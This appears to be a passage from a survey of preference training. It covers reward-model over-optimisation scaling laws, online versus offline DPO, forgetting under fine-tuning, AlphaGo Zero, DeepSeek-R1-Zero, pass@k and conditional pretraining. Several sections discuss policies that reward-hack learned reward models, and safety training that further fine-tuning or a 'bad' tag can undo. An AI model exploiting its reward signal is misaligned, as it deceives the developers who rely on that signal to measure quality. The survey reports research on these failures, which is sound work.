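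Judging may also be easier than writing, for neural networks as well as for people. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to explain why online preference training usually works better in practice than offline training on the same comparisons. Offline direct preference optimisation trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons. An online method first trains a reward model on those comparisons, then uses it to score new answers from the policy. People don't judge the new answers, so the online method gets no more information about their preferences than the comparisons contain. The paper proves that, under ideal conditions, both methods lead to the same policy.

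They tested this on Reddit summaries with Pythia, a family of open language models. Both methods used the same starting policy, human comparisons, training algorithm and settings. For the online method, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a new training pair. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the results. The online method won by 10 to 12 percentage points at every dataset size they tried. It also improved a policy that had already finished offline training, without new human labels.

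Several simpler explanations for the advantage fit the evidence poorly. More data was probably not the only reason, since nearly tripling the number of training examples by adding new prompts barely helped. The advantage also remained when all the original comparisons came from a single policy, and both methods had the same penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

The remaining explanation is the generation-verification gap, which means that judging an answer can require a simpler rule than producing one. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to learn that routes reaching the exit without crossing a wall are better than all others, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. A few comparisons may be enough to learn the simpler rule, and reinforcement learning can then search for a policy that satisfies it. An offline method has to learn the turns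 directly from the comparisons.

If this is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. For two-word summaries, where there is almost nothing to plan, the online method gained about one percentage point at most. In the second case, they scored each summary by how many words it shared, in order, with a particular human-written summary. A judge needs to know that summary to give a score, and anyone who knows it can write it out. The online method gained nothing, although a further round of offline training improved the score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

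These tests support the explanation but do not prove it. Two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement, and GPT-4o supplied both the training preferences and the final judgements in that test. The main experiments also compare two forms of preference training, so they provide only indirect evidence about what preferences add to imitation.

The gap also helps only if the policy already produces some good outputs, because a random policy would learn almost nothing from the best of 25 gibberish summaries.

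### How far the policy can move before the reward misleads it

Researchers call it over-optimisation when a reward model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths and asked labellers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but with much heavier training the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

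Measuring the whole curve takes far more judgements than people can affordably give. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let InstructGPT's reward model play the part of the labellers. They treated its scores as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained other reward models on these synthetic labels, trained policies on those models' scores, and measured the true reward along the way. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then under reinforcement learning the true reward followed

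$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 20. It falls back to its starting value at about 148, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training.

Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the true reward. Reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so even a pretrained reward model needs a minimum amount of feedback. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model.

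Unexpectedly, the KL penalty did not change the true reward at a given distance from the starting policy. It only made training settle sooner, much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues therefore left it out of their other experiments, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. In their set-up, distance from the starting policy predicted over-optimisation, but the penalty was not especially effective at preventing it. A developer without a penalty would have to decide when to stop training, which requires fresh human judgements because the reward model's score keeps rising after the true reward has peaked.

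This fits the gibberish from GPT-2, since a run without a penalty can go far past the peak. In the Minecraft experiment, the penalty probably helped in a different way, by preserving skills until they could earn a reward.

The safe distance from the starting model also depends on the method, so a limit that suits one method may be far too strict or too loose for another. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy's weights. It generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the starting model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is only about 5.9 when $n$ is 1,000. Reinforcement learning had to move much further to achieve the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways that have no effect on the reward.

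Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods of this kind when GPT-4's judgements stand in for the true reward. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the effect and may have made it worse. It is less clear how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for it.

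### What fine-tuning makes a model forget

When InstructGPT's scores on public tests fell despite its KL penalty, Ouyang and colleagues tried a stronger one. This greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the scores on two reading-comprehension tests, SQuAD and DROP. Penalizing distance from GPT-3 instead of from the supervised model gave similar results. Mixing in pretraining text worked better, although the final model still scored below GPT-3 on both tests and on translation. The penalty probably fell short because it applies only to the prompts used in training, which were customers' requests, and so doesn't directly limit changes in how the model handles other tasks, such as translating French.

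Supervised fine-tuning may damage a model's earlier abilities more than reinforcement learning does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions by each method and compared how much earlier ability the models kept at similar levels of success on the new task. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. It left earlier abilities almost unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning made the models worse at unrelated tasks. The loss was steepest in mathematics.

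Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation applies to tasks with more than one correct answer. Suppose a model is wrong half the time, gives one correct phrasing 40% of the time and gives another 10%. Reinforcement learning strengthens the correct answers the model already gives, so it can reach perfect accuracy by using the first phrasing 80% of the time and the second 20%. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then log 2, or 0.69. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use the second phrasing also reaches perfect accuracy, but with a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward converges to the perfectly accurate policy closest to the starting one.

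The distance between a model's outputs and the starting model's, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. Changes in the network's weights explained at most 58% in the image experiment, so staying close in outputs matters more than staying close in weights. The best predictor was a divergence averaged over the starting model's answers. The proof uses the reverse divergence, which explained 93%.

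Further tests suggest that the advantage comes from the data and not from reinforcement learning itself. In the image experiment, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the starting model's own outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model. On the chemistry questions, a method that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved much like full reinforcement learning, so learning from mistakes was not the main cause of the advantage.

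None of these rewards came from human preferences, and Shenfeld and colleagues say the pattern remains untested at the scale of frontier models. The results are still compatible with InstructGPT's losses, because a success-or-failure reward stops changing the policy once every answer succeeds, while a reward model can keep giving higher scores to more extreme answers. Preference training can therefore move the policy far from its starting point, even though the policy learns from its own output.

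### Preferences beside verifiable rewards in 2026

Human preferences are now one of several sources of reward, and training recipes in Lambert's textbook combine them with verifiable rewards. Swamy and colleagues name the reasoning models OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of training on a model's own answers. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which skipped supervised fine-tuning, started from a pretrained model.

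Verifiable rewards suit tasks such as solving an equation or writing code that passes a test, but many requests have no automatic check. In the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used to train InstructGPT's reward model, 46% asked for original text, 11% for brainstorming and 8% for chat. Classification, extraction and questions about a given text together made up only 8%. The mix has probably changed since 2022, as people now use language models for much more programming. But a developer who wants a model to write better stories or more tactful replies still needs judgements from people, or from an AI judge that stands in for them.

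The source of the reward also affects how far the policy can safely move. A reward based on a reliable check stays accurate however much the policy changes, so training can run for longer. A reward model learned from comparisons may become less accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point. The case for staying near that point is therefore stronger for preferences than for verifiable rewards, although long training on either can make a model forget what it learned earlier.

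## When the starting policy limits learning

Preference training is designed to keep a language model close to its starting policy, which makes sense only if the behaviour people want is also close to that policy. The main objection to fine-tuning is that it may not be. A policy that has learned from human examples starts with human habits, and feedback that makes its better answers more frequent may never teach it to do anything its teachers could not. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, make this argument about a program that learned the board game Go without human games, and attribute its strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

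Three different faults can cause such a limit:

- Missing behaviour. The starting policy gives the good behaviour so little probability that it never appears, so feedback cannot favour it.
- Overconfidence. The policy can produce the good behaviour but nearly always produces a familiar alternative.
- Weights that are hard to retrain. Even with good examples to learn from, a network that has already trained on other data learns more slowly, or generalises less well, than a new one would.

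Suppose a model usually proves a theorem by a long, familiar method, but once in 1,000 attempts it uses a short proof that readers would prefer. A batch of eight answers then has a 0.8% chance of containing the short proof. Drawing more samples can overcome the model's overconfidence in the long method, but this takes more compute. If the model never finds the short proof, it needs a demonstration. If its weights have become hard to retrain, resetting some of them may help more than extra samples or demonstrations.

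Starting from random weights avoids overconfidence and the effects of earlier training, but it makes the policy even less likely to produce the behaviour it needs to learn. Training from scratch is therefore promising only where even random behaviour produces informative feedback.

### AlphaGo with and without human games

DeepMind's first AlphaGo trained in the order that InstructGPT later followed. Its policy network learned to predict the moves of human experts, and reinforcement learning then refined it. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, started from random weights and learned only by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a training loop with four steps:

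1. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move and a value, which predicts the winner.
2. A tree search runs 1,600 simulations from that position, following moves that have a high probability or lead to high values. The program then chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's and its value towards the actual result. The updated network guides later searches.

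The loss for one position is

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the result of the game (+1 or −1), $v$ is the predicted result, $\pi$ lists the search's move probabilities and $p$ lists the network's. The last term discourages large weights. Suppose the network gives move A a 40% probability and move B 10%, but the search finds that B leads to better positions and visits it 1,000 times, against 400 for A. Training then pulls the network towards 62.5% for B and 25% for A. Because the search plays better than the network alone, the network always has a stronger player to imitate.

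| Program | Use of human games | Elo rating | Match against AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 3,739 | Lost 100–0 after Zero had trained for three days |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Imitation, then self-play | 4,858 | Lost 89–11 to a larger Zero that had trained for 40 days |
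| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | None | 5,185 | |

DeepMind gained less by leaving out human games than the 100–0 result suggests, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In a separate test, newer layers improved AlphaGo by over 600 Elo points, and merging its two networks into one added about 600 more. A 200-point Elo lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning.

AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it shared Zero's network design, learning algorithm and search method. But it started from human games, and it also used hand-designed input features and fast simulated games to evaluate positions. The 327-point gap could come from any of these differences.

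In Silver and colleagues' experiments, skill at predicting human moves was a poor guide to playing strength. They trained a network with Zero's design to predict human moves, and it predicted 60.4% of moves in a test set of mostly amateur games and 54.3% in professional games. The self-play networks predicted 49.0% of the professional moves after three days of training and 51.3% after 40 days, yet the self-play program beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. The self-play program also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207, although one sentence in the manuscript states the reverse.

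This experiment compares self-play with imitation alone, so it does not show that human games lower the level a program eventually reaches. To test that, DeepMind would have had to train two identical networks by self-play for the same time, starting only one of them from human games. AlphaGo Zero came to prefer some corner sequences that professionals had not known, as one would expect if the objection to human examples were right. But it was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, so human games would probably have saved time there.

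### Why Go suits a blank start

A Go game between two random players still produces a winner, so the network can learn from every game, whereas random play in the hardest Atari games produced mostly ties. Self-play also keeps the difficulty suitable, because the opponent improves along with the program.

AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go, so its search could calculate the position after any sequence of moves. It could play millions of games without physical risk, and a scoring procedure always determined the winner. Silver and colleagues list the rules and scoring procedure among the knowledge it used, along with the board's grid structure and symmetries, so "without human knowledge" in their title means without human games or strategy.

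Human preference tasks usually lack at least one of these advantages. A chat model can compete against itself by writing two answers, but no rule determines which is more tactful or how a user will reply. Judging one pair of answers for each of the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run would take people about 5,400 hours at four seconds a pair. That might be affordable, but human judgements are less consistent than Go scores, and using a reward model instead would encourage reward hacking over so many rounds.

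AlphaGo Zero's result therefore applies only partly to preference learning. Practice was similarly easy to generate for the simulated robots that learned from comparisons, but there was no automatic way to determine a winner.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: no example answers, but a pretrained model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. One of them, R1-Zero, skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning. Because of its pretraining, it still relied on much more human data than AlphaGo Zero, the system its name suggests. Its reward came from automatic checks on the final answer and on whether the model put its reasoning and answer in the required places. DeepSeek left out example solutions because it suspected that human patterns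 of reasoning would restrict exploration.

For each question, R1-Zero generated 16 answers, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answers get a score of +1.73 and the rest get −0.58. Training then makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they earn the same reward, so comparing them gives no direction for improvement. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the starting model cannot generate any correct answers.

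DeepSeek's base model was already right easily often enough for reinforcement learning to work. Before that training, it answered problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, correctly on 15.6% of attempts. If a model has that success rate on a question, 16 attempts have a 93% chance of including at least one correct answer. After 10,400 training steps, the resulting model, R1-Zero, reached 77.9%, or 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem. Its answers also became longer and more often included checks and alternative approaches.

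Some of these methods probably came from pretraining. DeepSeek says the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that a strong pretrained model can learn to reason better without a separate set of example solutions, but it provides no evidence about whether a language model with random weights could do so.

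R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, since its reward depended on the final answer and format. It was also weak at writing and general questions. To fix these problems, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning before starting reinforcement learning. It also added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek then trained the model on a broader set of example answers and did more reinforcement learning to produce R1.

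| Test | R1-Zero | After the readable examples | After reinforcement learning on reasoning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, mathematics | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard, with GPT-4 as judge | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

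R1 scored much higher than R1-Zero on following instructions and on benchmarks graded by an AI judge, but lower on CNMO and GPQA. The lower scores are compatible with DeepSeek's suspicion that example solutions restrict reasoning. However, the two models also differed in their rewards, training data and number of stages, so we cannot isolate the effect of the examples from the table.

DeepSeek used preference-based rewards far more cautiously than verifiable ones. Only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage used them, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek-V3, rather than human annotators, labelled the 66,000 pairs that trained the helpfulness reward model. Because of the risk of reward hacking, the long, lightly constrained exploration that produced R1-Zero may not be available for tasks such as creative writing.

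### How pass@k separates ability from reliability

R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% has two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to solve problems that it couldn't solve before, or it may have made solutions that the model already produced occasionally much more frequent. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct:

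$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success on one attempt. If $p$ is 2%, pass@1 is 2%, pass@8 is about 15% and pass@256 is about 99%. A model that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can therefore be almost certain to succeed at least once given enough attempts.

Reinforcement learning can improve pass@1 while reducing pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model solves the first on 30% of attempts and the second on 2%. Afterward, it solves the first on 90% and the second on 0%.

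| Model | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is the better choice for a user who reads one answer, but the base model might be a better starting policy for further training because it has better coverage.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts.

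A model that has hundreds of attempts at a numerical answer may guess it by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The same pattern appeared in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass every test by guessing.

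They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked only two problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reached a similar result with a smaller model. It examined 29 problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts. The paper also found that longer training produced a modest real gain in reasoning, in addition to a larger effect from formatting answers properly.

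Overconfidence explains only part of the lost pass@k. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's output as random as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. A model can evidently stay close to its starting policy on average and still lose that policy's rare successes.

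Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the conclusion that reinforcement learning adds nothing. They argue that most of standard training goes to problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. Further practice can make success more reliable, but it can't raise pass@256, and it concentrates the model's answers on fewer methods.

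In their experiment, training a 7-billion-parameter model from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised average pass@1 on two difficult tests from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems for which all eight attempts had failed. With no correct answers to reinforce, these updates could only make wrong answers less likely. Even so, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This is consistent with the proof about models that cannot generate any correct answers, because a model that fails eight times may still have some chance of success. The same is true of a model that fails 256 times. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance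 of failing 256 in a row, so some of the solutions that appear new may be ones the base model could already produce, but less often.

### New combinations of old skills

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a problem needs 20 steps, and a model gets each step right 60% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is below 1%. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but for practical purposes it has gained a new ability.

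*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates abilities by making the model better at sub-tasks it can already solve, until it can combine them. The choice of training tasks appears to matter. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models to insert items into data structures and delete them. Training on single operations helped little or not at all on tasks that mixed the two, while training on mixed sequences improved both kinds of task. The models apparently had to learn to switch between operations as well as perform each one.

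The model still has to acquire the component skills somehow. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that once models had learned the component skills, they needed relatively little further data to combine them. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) says it is unclear how far reinforcement learning can teach completely new skills.

Studies of the networks' internal workings do not settle the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but did by the end, and interpreted them as newly built. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the distribution of final outputs without reshaping how the model represented arithmetic errors. Both findings could be right, because a network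 could gain a few new features while most of its internal representations stayed the same.

Yue and colleagues found that training a base model on a stronger model's reasoning did reliably extend what it could do. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. When a model lacks a behaviour, better demonstrations may therefore help more than discarding the starting policy. None of these studies compared a pretrained model with one that began reinforcement learning from random weights, so their evidence that fine-tuning has limits does not show that a language model would do better without pretraining.

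Training on human preferences probably reduces variety too, since Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that RLHF makes a model's outputs less diverse. This could matter even more for poems or advice than for mathematics, because different people want different answers. The evidence for new abilities is harder to apply to preference training. In mathematics, a program can pick out one correct solution among 256, but a person would have to read 256 poems to find the best. A reward model could score the poems instead, but it might select one that it scores too highly. Preference training also tends to be shorter, which leaves less time to build new combinations of skills.

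### When earlier training makes a network harder to retrain

A starting policy's weights can also hinder learning, even when better examples are available. Ash and Adams tested this with image classifiers in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019). They trained a network on part of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, and then continued training it on the full collection. This "warm-started" network classified new photographs less accurately than one trained on the full collection from random weights. The gap was smaller when the first stage included more of the data.

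Their remedy, shrink and perturb, keeps some of the earlier training:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \text{noise}$$

It multiplies every weight by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and adds a small random amount. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, for example, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.4 plus noise. This closed the gap with the network that started from random weights. The labels were correct categories, so the experiment shows that earlier training can damage later learning even when the feedback is perfect. The experiment did not measure how often this happens with human preferences.

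Reinforcement learning can cause a similar problem without pretraining. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin and colleagues found that agents overfit to their earliest experience and then learned less from later, better experience. The researchers periodically reset the last few layers of the network to random weights but kept the stored experience. For an algorithm called SPR, these resets raised the average of the middle half of its scores from 0.380 to 0.478.

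A random start therefore does not protect against bad early habits. A policy that learns from comparisons may have the same problem, because its first experience comes from clumsy behaviour and an inaccurate reward model. PEBBLE's relabelling corrects the stored rewards but does not reset the policy's weights. SPR was trained with a known reward, so its results do not show whether resets would also reduce the number of human comparisons needed.

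*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) measured loss of plasticity, a declining ability to learn new material, in language models. The researchers trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, on eight languages in turn. After each cycle of 40 billion tokens, they copied the model and measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese, which was not among the eight.

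Every model eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined after the first cycle, while an 83-million-parameter model declined only after the seventh. Early training often helped, and the largest model's average loss while learning Vietnamese fell by more than 1.5% before rising. The amount of training before the decline grew more slowly than model size. Mixing the languages throughout did not prevent the decline, which suggests that abrupt changes of task are not its only cause.

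The largest model in this study was about 2,000 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the results do not show when a frontier model would become harder to teach. The study also tested learning a language from billions of tokens, whereas preference training teaches a model to choose among kinds of answer that it can mostly already give. InstructGPT learned a great deal from a little feedback after long pretraining, so any loss of plasticity did not prevent that.

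Resetting layers is also much less attractive for a large language model than for a game-playing agent. After a reset, SPR could use its stored experience to relearn what it had lost. For a language model, the equivalent of that experience is its pretraining text, and a few thousand human comparisons could not replace the lost knowledge.

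## Using human preferences during pretraining

Resetting a large language model is rarely practical, so developers rely on later training to correct its faults. The fourth premise of the argument for fine-tuning is that this correction works. Pretraining text contains insults, private addresses, false claims and faulty code, and a model that learns to predict such text also learns to produce it. If later training only makes these faults rarer, it may be better to use human feedback during pretraining.

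### Why corrected faults can return

Preference training with a KL penalty lowers the probability of a bad answer without making it zero. Suppose a model insults the user in one answer out of ten, and the reward model scores insults 5 points below everything else. With β at 1, the best policy makes insults about 150 times rarer relative to other answers, so about one answer in 1,300 is an insult. Most users will never see one, but further training could make them common again.

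*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) tested whether it is easier to train a model towards its fine-tuned behaviour or back towards its earlier behaviour. The researchers saved copies of a model at successive points in fine-tuning, then trained an earlier copy on the data for a later stage and a later copy on the data for an earlier stage. Training backwards gave a lower loss for every model and dataset they tried. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the proposed explanation that pretraining influences the model more strongly because it involves vastly more data than fine-tuning. It also describes how models fine-tuned on more good examples behaved better at first, but deteriorated faster when then trained on bad ones.

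*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that preference training often changes only the first few tokens of an answer, and that later fine-tuning on harmless data can undo it. If a model has mainly learned to open with a refusal, an answer that opens differently will continue much as it would have before preference training.

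This evidence concerns how easily old behaviour comes back under further training or pressure. It does not imply that faults return by themselves, so the risk is greater for a model that anyone can download and retrain than for one whose developer controls the weights. It also does not imply that the effects of feedback during pretraining would last longer. Researchers have to train models both ways to find out.

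### Five ways to learn from scored text

Korbak and colleagues did this with small language models of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Each started from random weights and trained on 3.32 billion tokens of web text and other documents, or of Python code. An automatic scorer stood in for human preferences in each of three tasks:

- For offensive language, a classifier trained on labelled comments estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic.
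- For personal data, a program counted items such as names, email addresses and phone numbers.
- For code style, another program counted departures from PEP8, the standard style guide for Python.

They compared ordinary pretraining with five objectives that use the scores.

| Objective | Treatment of low-scoring text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score and repeats the others | Best or second-best at avoiding unwanted text, but the largest loss of general ability on two tasks |
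| Conditional training | Keeps all the text and marks each sentence or line as good or bad | Best overall balance |
| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of the tokens in bad sentences | Large improvement on toxicity, small on the other tasks |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives bad sentences less weight in the loss | Small improvement, with a clear loss of general ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Does the same after subtracting a predicted score from the actual one | Similar to reward-weighted regression |

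Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's contribution to the loss by exp(reward/β), the same factor that appears in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. With β at 0.5, a sentence with a reward of −1 gets about 0.14 times the weight of one with a reward of 0. The model still learns to imitate the low-reward sentence, but less strongly. Filtering avoids this by removing the whole document, but then the model can't learn anything else from it.

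### How conditional training works

Conditional training lets a model learn from bad text without imitating it by default. Suppose a document about a library contains three sentences, and the classifier gives the second a 90% chance of being toxic and the others 1%. With a threshold of 50%, the training text becomes:

| Marker placed before the sentence | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Good | The library closes at six on Fridays. |
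| Bad | Only a moron would turn up at seven. |
| Good | It opens again on Saturday morning. |

The model then learns to predict the next token as usual, with the markers as part of the text. To generate an answer, the researchers put the "good" marker first, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed it in training.

Suppose 1,000 sentences in the training text begin with "My new neighbour is" and 50 of them end in an insult. A model with ordinary pretraining would learn to complete the phrase with an insult 5% of the time. If the classifier catches 45 of the 50 insults and makes no other mistakes, 955 sentences carry the "good" marker, and five of those are insults. After that marker, the model should produce an insult only about 0.5% of the time, although it has learned grammar and vocabulary from all 1,000 sentences. The remaining insults come from the classifier's misses,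 so the method can be no more accurate than the classifier.

In the experiment, conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of the model's output to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining. It did slightly better than ordinary pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage, but worse on programming problems. Only filtering matched ordinary pretraining on those problems, and only when the model had 100 attempts.

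The improvement also held up against prompts designed to provoke bad output, though not completely. Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT write such prompts, then write more modelled on the most successful ones. After ten rounds, models pretrained with conditional training still produced up to ten times less toxic text and personal data than ordinarily pretrained models. But their scores were still getting worse, with no sign of levelling off. Conditional training also teaches the model what bad text looks like, and anyone who can place the "bad" marker in front of a prompt can ask for it.

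### Feedback throughout, or only at the end

To test late correction, Korbak and colleagues took models that had completed half or nine-tenths of ordinary pretraining and trained them with the scores on the remaining tokens. They tried all five objectives. More training with the scores typically gave cleaner output, as in the results for personal data.

| When training used the scores | Tokens trained with scores | Items of personal data per 1,000 characters |
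|---|---|---|
| From the start | 3.32 billion | 1.3 |
| In the second half | 1.66 billion | 1.8 |
| In the last tenth | About 0.3 billion | 2.3 |

The model trained with feedback from the start also resisted hostile prompts for longer. Its personal-data score took ten rounds of these prompts to fall to the level that a model with late feedback reached after one.

The late feedback in this experiment was supervised fine-tuning on existing text, with the same objectives as before, not RLHF. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it did not match the supervised results, though a better-tuned version might have. The experiment therefore doesn't show how pretraining with feedback compares with the method that produced InstructGPT, even though its results are often used as a reason to doubt RLHF.

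The experiment also varied the timing and amount of feedback together. The model with early feedback had scores for ten times as many tokens as the one that received them only in the last tenth of training, and Korbak and colleagues conclude that the result depends closely on how much feedback a model receives. The comparison favored late correction in one respect, because they gave it 10% or 50% of the training budget, whereas the fine-tuning studies they cite used between 0.1% and 1.6%. But isolating the effect of timing would require comparing early and late feedback with the same number of scores.

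Another weakness is that the same scorers guided training and measured the results. If the classifier failed to recognise a certain kind of insult, the model could keep producing it and still get a good score.

### Tags in larger models

Later researchers have used conditional training on much larger models. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from random weights. A language model rated part of the training text on qualities such as expertise and accuracy, and a label from "low" to "high" preceded each rated document. The average score on eight tests rose from 43.1 to 48.7, and the score on school mathematics problems from 35.8 to 50.2. The labels rated text quality, so the experiment shows that conditional training works at this scale but not that it instils lasting values.

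In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) come closer to addressing values. They scored 600 billion tokens for harmfulness using a classifier trained on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4. They then rewrote harmful passages to explain the danger, added examples of refusals, and inserted a warning tag into harmful text. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, these changes lowered the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.4%. They also report that when a model learned the tag only in fine-tuning, later fine-tuning on harmless data broke the association between the tag and harmful text.

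These measures can work better when introduced partway through pretraining than from the first token. Sam and colleagues trained the same kind of model on safe text first and introduced the measures after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were safest. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at about 20% was best. Starting at 0% was best only with a special search procedure, which generates ten continuations at once and discards the half that the model rates most likely to lead to a warning tag.

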